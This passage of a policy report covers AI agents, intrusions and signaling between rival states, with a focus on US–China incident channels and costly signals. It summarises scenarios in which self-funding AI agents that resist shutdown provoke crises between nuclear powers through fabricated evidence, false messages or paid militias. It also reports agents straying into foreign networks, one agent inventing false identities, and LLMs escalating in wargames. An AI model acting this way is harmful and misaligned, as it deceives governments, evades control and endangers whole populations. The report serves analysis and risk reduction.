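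No such exchange has become public, and a state can prevent one by requiring a person to approve any action outside its own networks. It may be reluctant to do so if it thinks waiting for approval would mean losing. Agents don't have to be very capable to cause this problem. In a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts concluded that even agents that can work alone only briefly could create new difficulties with control, escalation and attribution.

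### Language models as advisers

AI decision support already affects real operations. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and that the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) adds that officials found that the report was wrong shortly before the planned operation.

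The error arose entirely on the American side, as China had not sent any signal. But if the operation had gone ahead, China would have seen an armed interception and had to work out why the US had ordered it.

Wargames give some idea of how language models interpret a rival's moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signaled intentions they did not plan to act on. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations (AI Frontiers, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, 2026), but Payne found that all-out strategic attacks were rare.

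Payne also found that conflicts sped up when both sides considered each other credible. In Case 1 of the signaling model, by contrast, a believable threat prevents a war. If AI models advise both governments, making signals credible again may not be enough to keep the peace.

Earlier studies had similar results. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five older models run imaginary countries, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive.

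These results show how models behave when they play leaders, but governments are more likely to use them as analysts whose work a person reviews. Companies have also released newer models since Payne's study. The case of the Chinese ship suggests a more ordinary danger, that people act on a model's mistake because it looks like a normal intelligence report. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly warn that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information.

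### Could an AI agent start a war between two states?

In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party deliberately causes a war between two nuclear-armed states or worsens a crisis between them. Strategists usually imagine the third party as an ally, a smaller nuclear state or a terrorist group that stands to gain. Panda (2026) argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that it could also be an AI agent.

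Panda has in mind agents that earn or steal enough money to pay for their own computing and so keep running without human help. They would be harder to shut down than agents in a company's data centre. If two nuclear powers were trying to restrict the computing such an agent relied on, it might create a crisis between them as a distraction. It wouldn't need to want a war or touch a nuclear system to do this.

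An agent could do this by paying a militia to start fighting on a disputed border, sending false messages between the two governments, or carrying out a cyberattack that appears to come from one of them. In Panda's most elaborate example, an agent poses online as an independent analyst of one state's missile programme and builds a perfect record. In a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the state has moved its warheads to a forward base. The other state, whose intelligence service trusts the source, raises the alert level of its own forces.

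Most of these scenarios require several unlikely things to happen together. The agent has to support itself, and early agents of this kind might well run out of money. It has to see a benefit in a crisis, even though a nuclear war could destroy the data centres and power stations it depends on. It also has to fool intelligence services that can check its claims against satellite images and informants. Panda acknowledges that the fake analyst would work only if the other state wasn't using agents of similar ability to check the evidence. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents supported itself, and none is known to have tried to set two states against each other.

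An AI agent that wanted a crisis would be hard to deter because it might not respond to sanctions or retaliation at all, as Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025).

Panda's last scenario is the most plausible because the agent doesn't have to plan anything. A government that already expects the worst detects an agent deep in a crisis, can't establish who runs it, and concludes that its rival does. American investigators made a similar mistake in 1998, when they blamed Iraq for the teenagers' intrusions. A war that began this way would not strictly be catalytic, because the third party would not have caused it deliberately.

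## Incident channels and proof that an act was an accident

When an AI agent strays into a rival's network, the agent's home government wants the rival to know that nobody ordered the intrusion, ideally before the rival decides how to respond. The government can easily say so, but the rival may not believe it.

### Why a true explanation can fail

The United States had to convince China that an attack was an accident in May 1999, when its aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war with Yugoslavia and killed three people. American officials said the CIA had picked the wrong building, partly because its maps were out of date. President Clinton apologised, and a senior diplomat flew to Beijing to explain what had gone wrong. The US later paid $28 million for the building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. China's government said the explanation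 was unconvincing. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), China's leader, Jiang Zemin, refused for several days to take Clinton's call.

Calling the embassy bombing an accident did not show that it was one, because a state that had bombed the embassy on purpose would have had the same reason to say so.

Assurances without proof work better when both sides want to avoid a war and can soon check what the other says. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson sent aircraft and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that they were only going to investigate. He offered no proof. But if the aircraft had attacked Egypt, Moscow would soon have known, and Johnson would have had trouble reassuring it in the next crisis.

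A phone call also seems to have helped in autumn 2020, when China feared that President Trump would start a crisis before the US election. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that this would not happen. Freeman and McFarland count the call as a success, partly because unofficial contacts had already passed China's concerns to the Pentagon. The call's effect is uncertain, since the crisis might not have happened anyway.

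Concern for its reputation can also keep a state honest, especially if its agents often cause accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has 6 accidents a year and avoids 10 units of harm from retaliation each time its rival believes its explanation. Being believed then saves it 60 units a year. Passing off one deliberate intrusion as an accident would save it another 10. But if the rival has a 30% chance of exposing the lie, and would then reject all the state's explanations for a year, the lie would lose the state 18 units on average, so it does better to be honest. A state with only one accident every ten years would lie, because being believed about real accidents saves it an average of only 1 unit a year.

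This restraint depends on the rival having a good chance of exposing lies. In the example, lying is the better choice whenever that chance is below about 17%, and evidence of who ordered an intrusion is often scarce.

### What makes the claim more believable

A state can do several things to support its claim that an intrusion was an accident, but each is evidence only if it would be harder for a state that had ordered the intrusion.

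| What the state does | Could a state that ordered the intrusion do it too? | Why an honest state might not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks up quickly | Yes, and more easily, because it knew from the start | It may not know yet |
| Admits the intrusion before the victim finds it | Yes, but it gives up its access | It may not know yet, or may hope nobody notices |
| Hands over the agent's activity logs | It could forge them, but they must match the traces on the victim's servers | The logs reveal what its AI models can do |
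| Stops the agent | Yes, and it could start another later | It may have lost control of the agent |
| Pays for the damage | Yes | It may not want to accept legal responsibility |
| Lets the victim inspect the operator's records and question staff | Only by staging a convincing accident | Inspectors could learn unrelated secrets |

**Admission before discovery** is probably the most useful of these when the intruder still has something to lose. A spying state wants to stay hidden, and a state planning an attack has little reason to reveal an intruder in its rival's command network.

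In the earlier example, a state faced 20 deliberate intrusions and 6 accidents a year and retaliated for all of them, because it couldn't tell them apart. Suppose its rival now reports 4 intrusions as accidents before the state finds them, and is lying about 1 of them. A reported intrusion then has only a 25% chance of being deliberate, so the state ignores it. The state still retaliates for the other 22, but its yearly loss falls from 180 to 100. However, the 3 unreported accidents now look more suspicious, because the chance that an unreported intrusion is deliberate rises from 77% to 86%.

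An admission is less convincing when the intruder has already finished, because a state that has copied the files it wanted loses little by giving up its access. A state may also confess because it has learned that the victim is about to find the intruder, so the victim should check whether its own staff raised an alarm before the admission.

Speed helps mainly because it lets a state admit an intrusion before the victim discovers it. Speed alone can mislead, since a state that ordered the intrusion can have its apology ready, while an honest one first has to find out what happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion and then at least another 29 to email the Australian government.

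Activity logs can show what the agent was told to do and what it did next. A forger would have to match thousands of entries to the times and commands recorded on the victim's servers. But the most important entries, the instructions, are easier to forge because they are short and leave no trace on those servers. Even genuine logs showing that nobody ordered the intrusion wouldn't prove it was an accident, because an intelligence agency could have given the agent an innocent task in the hope that it would break in somewhere useful.

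Stopping the agent limits the damage, and the victim can often see that the activity has ended. But stopping it is weak evidence of intent, because launching a replacement takes little effort. If the activity continues after an apology, the victim can conclude that the apology was false or that the state responsible has lost control of the agent.

Paying compensation is weaker evidence of an accident than it looks. Suppose retaliation would do 10 units of damage to the accused state, and the victim asks for 6 units in compensation to let the matter go. The accused state would rather pay whether the act was accidental or deliberate, and if it was deliberate, the state also keeps what it stole. If the victim asked for more than 10, the state would refuse in either case. Compensation may still make it politically easier for the victim's leaders to accept an explanation they half believe.

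Inspection is the hardest step to fake, because the victim chooses the questions. It is also the step rivals are least likely to allow, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the state is hiding something about the intrusion.

### The US–China agreement

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel that could carry admissions of this kind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the proposal did not include export controls on AI chips. China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the US that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

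Both governments published the outcome after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ only slightly.

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
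| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the older term, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The two governments therefore probably mean the same technology.

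Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

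On 10 November Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would let the two sides alert each other to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). An analysis by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, said China had yet to set out a clear public agenda, which left the US to shape much of the discussion. It also cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

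It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed not to launch major military operations without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither a dialogue session nor the opening of the channel. The governments may count the summit as the exchange. The promise about military operations would not have prevented the 2026 accidents, which happened during companies' research and testing.

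### Which incidents the channel should cover

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked on a similar channel before the September agreement. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel run by civilian agencies, with regular exchanges so that staff know how to use it in an emergency. The State Department could lead for the United States, while CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, supplied technical knowledge. China could pair its foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

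Setting up a call on the existing defence phone link between the US and China takes 48 hours' notice, and the officials on it may know little about AI. When the two governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch.

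Elmgren and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave out arguments about who was responsible. This could make the channel easier to use, because a state could send the address an agent was using and the time it got in without first settling a dispute about motives. But they define an incident as something that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare intrusion would not qualify, since the agent mostly read files. A similar intrusion at a rival's defence ministry might not qualify either, even though the rival could easily mistake it for preparation for war.

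*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a standing dialogue that could help with such cases. The two sides would set up notification procedures, agree on definitions, share information routinely and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model the dialogue on the US–China agreement on military maritime consultation.

### Lessons from earlier arrangements

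The best-known crisis line is the one Johnson used in 1967. Washington and Moscow had set it up four years earlier, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that diplomatic messages travelled too slowly. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages by telegraph during that crisis, and according to Lawfare, the ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. Leaders later used the line in several Cold War crises, but this does not show how much it helped, since leaders who use a hotline usually want to avoid war already. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and catastrophic risk, finds that their effectiveness is highly uncertain.

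China has often declined to use its crisis lines with the United States. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons. Chinese leaders see crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders" that encourage the US to take risks near China. They may also want to use a crisis to show resolve or gain leverage. Junior officials avoid talking to foreigners until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days.

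China seems to behave differently when it fears a war. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) interviewed an expert who said that Beijing typically prefers private, direct messages when it is genuinely worried about escalation. That preference fits the 2020 call and suggests that a rival might answer a call about an agent that has reached something vital but ignore one about a lesser intrusion.

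A written notice about an agent would be useful even if nobody answered it, because the victim could still fix the vulnerability. Freeman and McFarland cite risk researcher Christian Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based line on which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 came after American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other so closely that some collided. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, use standard signals and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. They also met every year to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement worked without anyone having to prove what a captain had intended, because it mostly covered conduct that both crews could see. Once mock attacks were banned, carrying one out was also stronger evidence of intent.

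Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in a 2021 report for CNAS. Their idea suits drones and uncrewed ships, whose movements other forces can watch. It is harder to apply to software agents, because the victim may see nothing until it examines its servers weeks later.

A closer precedent for cyber incidents is the 2013 arrangement between the US and Russia. It linked their computer emergency teams, let them send notices through the centres that already handled nuclear notifications, and added a phone line between senior security officials. Its best-known use was in October 2016, when the US accused Russia of interfering in the American election and warned it against doing so. In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel. The two countries therefore lost an important way to explain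 a cyber accident when a misunderstanding would have been most dangerous.

### When the government has nothing to report

A navy can ask a warship's captain what happened, but an AI agent may belong to a company that finds out about an intrusion weeks or months later, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. Until then, the company's government has nothing to report.

Such delays matter because an admission is most convincing if it comes before the victim finds the intruder. Suppose the defenders of a guarded military network have a 30% chance of finding an intruder each week. If the operator takes 12 weeks to report it, as OpenAI did in Australia, there is a 99% chance that the defenders find it first, compared with 30% if the operator takes one week. On a poorly watched statistics portal, where the chance of discovery might be 5% a month, a 12-week delay would give the defenders only about a 13%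 chance of finding it first. Operators are therefore most likely to report too late where an intruder would cause the most alarm.

If the victim finds the agent and asks about it through the channel, an honest government may have to say that it doesn't know, which a guilty government would probably say too. The honest government could do better by asking its AI companies to search their records and promising an answer by a fixed time. CAISI would be well placed to organise this, since Elmgren and Koh describe it as the US government's main contact with the leading developers.

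However, Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries' domestic systems for reporting AI incidents are underdeveloped. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. The administration may therefore have to rely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. A California law passed in 2025 gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defined such incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a quiet intrusion into a foreign ministry might not count.

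Companies may also delay telling the victim because they want to finish investigating, as OpenAI did. But the first notice doesn't need to be a full account, because the victim can start work with a list of addresses and times.

A government that learns of an incident promptly may still not tell the state affected. If a company's agent has found a way into a rival state's ministry, the government's intelligence agency might want to use it. Keeping quiet for that reason would turn an accident into a deliberate operation, and the rival would be right to suspect the government. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a reporting system that routes every incident through intelligence officials would make it more likely.

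### False excuses

States can also use a channel for reporting accidents to lie. If a state always forgave intrusions that its rival admitted, the rival could steal what it wanted and then report an accident. As with accidents that nobody admits, each honest admission would give cover for up to three false ones.

States can already make false excuses without an incident channel, but a channel can make those excuses easier to test. A state that sends an early notice commits to specific facts, such as when its agent got in and what the agent reached, before it knows what the victim's investigators will find. The victim can also compare notices over time, and a state will soon have trouble explaining repeated accidents that reach the same negotiating papers.

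The victim could be lenient only when its rival's notice arrives before the intrusion is discovered and helps remove the intruder. A spy that sent such a notice would lose its access. A thief that has quickly taken what it wanted no longer needs that access, so the channel offers little protection against ordinary espionage. It is more useful against intruders that stay hidden to prepare for a war, because an attacker that reported them would lose the access it was preparing to use.

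A false claim that an intrusion was an accident would be most dangerous just before an attack. The state planning the attack might send a message blaming a stray agent for an intrusion its rival had already found in a command network. The rival can act on the technical details in such a message, but has no reason to relax its defenses because of it.

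## Ways to make signals costly again

A state that wants rivals to read its intentions correctly can attach new costs to what it says and does. This works only if a state with the opposite intention would lose too much by doing the same, and rivals can see whether the state has really taken on those costs.

*Decoding Intentions* (CSET, 2023) gave an early list of such measures, applying Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. A government could tie its hands by publicly promising to test its AI models, or sink costs by building test facilities. Continuing to verify AI systems and account for AI chips would be an installment cost, and investing in models whose workings people can understand would be a reducible cost.

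This classification shows when a state bears the cost of a signal, but not whether that cost would be higher for a hostile state than for a peaceful one. A government planning attacks also wants agents it has tested and understands, so a new test facility reveals little about its aims. CSET warns that signals can contradict each other, and that the openness they require can conflict with privacy and security.

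### Which costs can show restraint

Patell and Guest's model shows which kinds of costly signal could reassure a rival when one state is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. In this three-stage game, state A is either restrained, meaning it would gain nothing by using the advantage to crush state B, or aggressive, meaning it would gain a great deal. A knows which type it is and first chooses how large a signal to send. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides. If B holds back, A gets the advantage and decides whether to use it.

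In the table, each side loses 10 from a preventive war, and an aggressive A gains 50 by crushing B. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrative.

| Signal | When A pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No size works: a restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid war, an aggressive A up to 60 |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The same |
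| Tying hands | Later, only if it attacks B | A penalty of 50 or more stops both types from attacking |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it leaves B alone | A deposit of 50 or more stops both types from attacking |

With tied hands or a deposit, both types of A send the signal, so B still doesn't know which it faces. But B is safe with either, because even an aggressive A would be worse off if it attacked. A measure can therefore keep the peace without revealing intent, as long as it makes a hostile state prefer not to attack.

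B can tell the types of A apart if an aggressive A fears B catching up so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. With a penalty of 60 or more, this A refuses to tie its hands, which reveals that it is aggressive, and B attacks, starting a war.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that make restraint harder to show. The **power shift** problem is that the penalty must outweigh what A could gain once A is far stronger. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a state that AI has made much richer, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it. The **type shift** problem is that a restrained government can become aggressive, or lose power to one that is. If B would lose 100 by being crushed and 10 by fighting a preventive war, it should hold back only when it puts the chance of such a change at 10% or less.

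That calculation assumes that a government that turned aggressive would attack despite the penalty. A penalty larger than anything the new government could gain would restrain it too, and so would solve both problems. Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be that large.

They are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which B doubts that a decisive advantage is possible or that A will get one. If B thinks A has only a 20% chance of getting the advantage, B can tolerate up to a 50% chance that A would use it.

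### What carries over to probes

The main result also applies to a state that probes its rival's networks, because that state gains from being trusted by a rival that then lowers its guard. Payments that a state makes whether or not it keeps its promise are therefore poor evidence of restraint, and penalties for breaking the promise are better evidence.

The power shift problem mostly doesn't apply here. A state gains far less from a probe than from world dominance, so a modest penalty can be enough, and the victim will still be able to retaliate next year. The type shift problem still applies, because a new government can resume the intrusions that the last one gave up.

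A state can often hide a probe, though it can't hide crushing its rival, so a penalty deters probing only if the chance of being caught is high enough. If a probe is worth 2 and the penalty is 10, a 30% chance of being caught is enough because the expected penalty is 3, but a 10% chance isn't because the expected penalty is only 1.

In the game, a restrained state never incurs the penalty, because it never attacks. But a real state would sometimes incur it for intrusions it never ordered, if its companies' AI agents strayed into foreign networks. Tying its hands would therefore burden even an honest state, as do the other methods of reassurance that Yoder describes.

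The game also deals only with restraint. It says nothing about how a state could use a probe to show that it will fight.

### A pledge to answer for every agent

A government could publicly promise to take responsibility for every agent anyone launches from its territory. It would investigate each intrusion, report what it found by a fixed date, and pay for the damage. It would give up the excuse that a private company was to blame.

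A state's promise in advance to pay for intrusions is better evidence of its intent than compensation offered after one, because the promise costs more to a state that plans more intrusions. Suppose the state owes 5 for each intrusion that investigators trace, and they trace 4 in 10, for an average of 2 per intrusion. A state with 6 accidental intrusions a year would pay 12. If it also ordered 18 intrusions worth 1.5 each, it would gain 27 but pay another 36. If investigators traced only 2 in 10, it would pay only 18 for the ordered intrusions, so they would be worthwhile.

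A rival might also launch its own agents from rented servers in the pledging state and leave that state to answer for them. The United States would be especially exposed because it hosts so many data centres. A government could avoid this by answering only for agents run by its own agencies and companies and promising to investigate the rest.

Rivals may blame the US for what private companies do even if American officials object to taking that blame. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

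The more serious objection is that the state may break its promise. Voters may not punish it for doing so, since audience costs are usually weak for assurances. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment in which audience costs did make assurances credible.

Allies could instead punish a state for breaking a promise by treating its other commitments as less reliable. Yoder notes that this requires allies who matter to the state, disapprove of it breaking its word to a rival, and could credibly threaten to leave. An ally that depends entirely on the state for its defence can do little. A government could rely less on any audience by writing the pledge into law and setting aside the money beforehand.

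The pledge also has to be consistent with the state's other actions. A government that promised to take responsibility for every agent while hiring private companies to hack foreign criminals would send contradictory signals, the problem CSET warned about.

### A named official who approves operations

A state could declare that no agent may carry out a consequential cyber operation, such as damaging equipment or disrupting public services, without a named official's approval. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* argues that officials should decide how to divide work between people and machines and tell allies and adversaries what they decide. It cites research suggesting that national security experts may be less forgiving of mistakes by AI-directed systems than of human mistakes, partly because they want to punish a rival for handing lethal decisions to a machine.

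Adopting this rule reveals little about a state's aims, because an aggressive government could adopt it as easily as a peaceful one and have its named official approve more attacks. But if the state follows the rule, a rival that suffers a consequential operation can infer that someone chose it. That would make both threats and deliberately limited replies easier to read.

Outsiders can't see whether officials follow an internal rule. Exceptions can also weaken the rule, as American law on covert action shows. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees of Congress within 48 hours of approving a covert action and before it begins. But the president can restrict the notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances, or give no notice beforehand and explain why later. According to Patell and Guest, Congress could in practice remain uninformed indefinitely.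 They suggest replacing the requirement to report "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline.

Overseers help because some have reasons to object. A legislator from an opposing party may complain publicly if the government ignores the rule, and a rival state can watch for such complaints. A government could also publish how many operations it approved each year without describing them. This would be weak evidence in a democracy, and weaker in a state whose legislature never challenges its leaders.

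Rules for companies' agents are easier to check when the model is public. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. A rival state could test a public model thousands of times to see whether it refuses to enter foreign networks. But it couldn't test the models that companies keep for themselves, and the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was one of these.

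### Targets that both sides leave alone

Two rivals could agree not to send agents into each other's nuclear command systems, even to look around. To keep this promise, a state planning a first strike would have to give up access it badly wants. A state with no such plan would give up less, though still something, because spying on nuclear forces can warn of an attack.

The agreement would be hard to verify, since a hostile state could sign it and keep hiding in the network. But finding an intruder would be much stronger evidence of hostile intent. In the earlier example, finding an intruder in the command network raised leaders' estimate of the chance of a strike from 1% to only about 3%, because they found intruders 30% of the time when no strike was coming. If an agreement cut that rate to 1%, finding an intruder would raise the estimate to about 48%.

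A clearer signal is therefore more dangerous when it is wrong. A single stray agent could persuade leaders that the chance of a nuclear strike was nearly 50%. States should adopt such an agreement only if they also have reliable controls to keep their companies' agents out of these systems and a fast way to report any that get in.

Drawing up the list also creates a secrecy problem, because a state that tells a rival which satellites and networks are off limits reveals which ones its nuclear forces use. It could begin with systems its rival already knows about, such as early-warning satellites. That would reveal less than a complete list but leave out some of the shared networks where accidents are most likely.

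### Giving up vulnerabilities

When a government finds a flaw in widely used software, it can keep the flaw for its own hackers or tell the maker, who can then fix it. Disclosure signals restraint better than spending money does, because it destroys something an attacker wants. A rival can also check the disclosure by testing whether the flaw is real and how much damage an attacker could have done with it.

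Disclosing a security flaw signals peaceful intent only if the state could have used the flaw and would have trouble replacing it. A government has good reason to report flaws in software its own hospitals rely on, whatever its intentions. Disclosing a flaw in equipment that only its rival uses would be stronger evidence.

AI agents make flaws easier to find, just as they make probes easier to run, so disclosing flaws becomes a weaker signal of restraint. If a state has found 100 useful flaws and needs 10 for its planned attack, it can disclose 80 and still attack as planned. The rival sees the 80 disclosures but can't tell how many flaws remain. As agents find flaws faster, a state has to disclose more of them, or rarer ones, to show the same restraint.

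Intelligence agencies will object that disclosing flaws also protects criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Losing the ability to use the flaws against these targets is part of what makes the signal credible, but honest governments lose it too. They are therefore likely to disclose only flaws they can spare, and hostile governments can do the same.

### Continuing inspection

Two rivals could let inspectors regularly visit data centres, check the records of what agents did there, and confirm that controls still worked. This is an installment cost, because each state keeps spending money and giving up secrecy for as long as it admits the inspectors.

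In Patell and Guest's game, installment costs reveal nothing, but the game includes only the payment, not what inspectors learn. Inspectors might discover an order to attack, so a state giving such orders would have more to fear from inspection than a peaceful one.

Inspectors can show what one data centre does much more easily than they can prove that no hostile agents exist anywhere. Patell and Guest say inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret AI systems. This would be hard even for the huge data centres that train advanced models, and far harder for agents on ordinary rented servers. A state could also use a few inspected centres to make itself look harmless.

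The state can also stop admitting inspectors, which is the weakness Quek found in installment costs. An agreement could help by penalizing a state that ends inspections early. Even without a penalty, an expulsion is a useful warning. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the international inspectors at its Yongbyon nuclear site, and the next month it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

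### Deposits that a state loses if it attacks

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, because they don't depend on voters or allies punishing anyone. A state could give a third party something valuable, which it would lose if it broke its promise. If it gave money, however, it could wait to get it back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips located in a country that the owner doesn't control. The owner could use the chips remotely while it kept its promise, and the host could seize or destroy them if it didn't.

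There may be no politically acceptable deposit large enough to deter a state with a decisive advantage, and that state might take the deposited chips back by force. Probes can be deterred with much smaller deposits. If a probe is worth 2 to a state and a neutral panel has a 20% chance of finding that state guilty, a deposit of 10 is enough to deter the probe.

But the panel would need a high standard of proof, because a third state could stage an intrusion to make its enemy lose the deposit. If that standard cut the chance of a guilty finding to 5%, the deposit would have to be 40. Honest states would also want the panel to excuse accidents, which would let dishonest states again claim that their intrusions were accidental.

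An automatic penalty would avoid arguments about whether to punish, but states could still dispute what happened. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a nearly automatic penalty. If one party reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in August 2025, and the UN restored the sanctions the next month. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so the penalty still depended on other states' willingness to enforce it.

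### Identifiers for agents

An agent could carry a digital identifier that shows who runs it and what it is allowed to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls this traceable identity. It recommends credentials that expire, cover only specified tasks and can't pass from one agent to another. These credentials would let others check who they are dealing with, trace actions afterwards, and intervene when an agent malfunctions.

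*AgentDID* (2026) describes a way for AI agents to prove their identity. An agent's operator registers a unique identifier for the agent and gives it a cryptographic key. An issuer then checks where the agent came from, which AI model it uses and which tools it can reach, and issues credentials that record the results. The agent signs these credentials with its key whenever it has to prove its identity.

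A state that wanted to answer an attack without starting a war could digitally sign its reply, so that the rival wouldn't mistake it for one of many other intrusions. A government might sign a hack it meant as a message, which would distinguish it from secret probes, which no government would sign. The signature would be better evidence than a bare claim of responsibility, which anyone can make, because signing requires the right key. To claim responsibility privately, the state could use a type of digital signature that convinces only the intended recipient. The recipient could have produced the same signature, so can't use it as proof to anyone else.

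The victim of an unsigned intrusion could infer that nobody meant it as an official message. The state could still be involved, because it would leave its name off any operation it wanted to disown. The intrusion might be spying, preparation for an attack, a crime or an accident, and the victim would need other evidence to tell which.

Identifiers on companies' agents would help with accidents. In the earlier example, a state faced 20 deliberate intrusions and 6 accidents a year and lost 180 by retaliating for all of them. Suppose 5 of the accidents now carry a company's identifier, and so do 2 of the deliberate intrusions, because the rival uses companies as cover.

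| Intrusions | Deliberate | Accidental | Chance that one is deliberate | Better choice | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an identifier | 2 | 5 | 29% | Ignore | 20 |
| Without one | 18 | 1 | 95% | Retaliate | 30 |

The state's total loss falls from 180 to 50, but the one accident without an identifier now looks almost certainly deliberate. The rival could also learn to use identifiers to disguise deliberate intrusions. It could send up to 15 of these under company names before the state would do better to retaliate for them.

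This works only if an agent still carries its identifier when it misbehaves. An agent that breaks into a server may never present its credentials, and the one AISI was testing had invented false identities. A data centre could instead label all the traffic its agents send. Thieves could also steal a key and use it to frame its owner, and an owner could falsely claim that its key had been stolen.

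A valid identifier also would not show that an agent was following orders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that a credential establishes who is acting and with what authority, but not how reliable the agent is.

The technology is also immature. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that it was too early to know whether such schemes would work at scale or resist tampering. *AI Identity* (2026) found that no technical standard covered the whole chain by which a person passes authority to an agent. Rivals would also have to agree on what a signed hack meant. CSET has suggested testing signals in exercises and talks with competitors, which would be one way to find misunderstandings early.

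### Reducing what a false signal can gain

The state that receives the signals can also make them more informative. Yoder suggests that a state unsure of a rising rival could adopt limited containment whatever the rival does. A hostile rival then has less reason to pretend to be friendly, because it will meet some opposition anyway.

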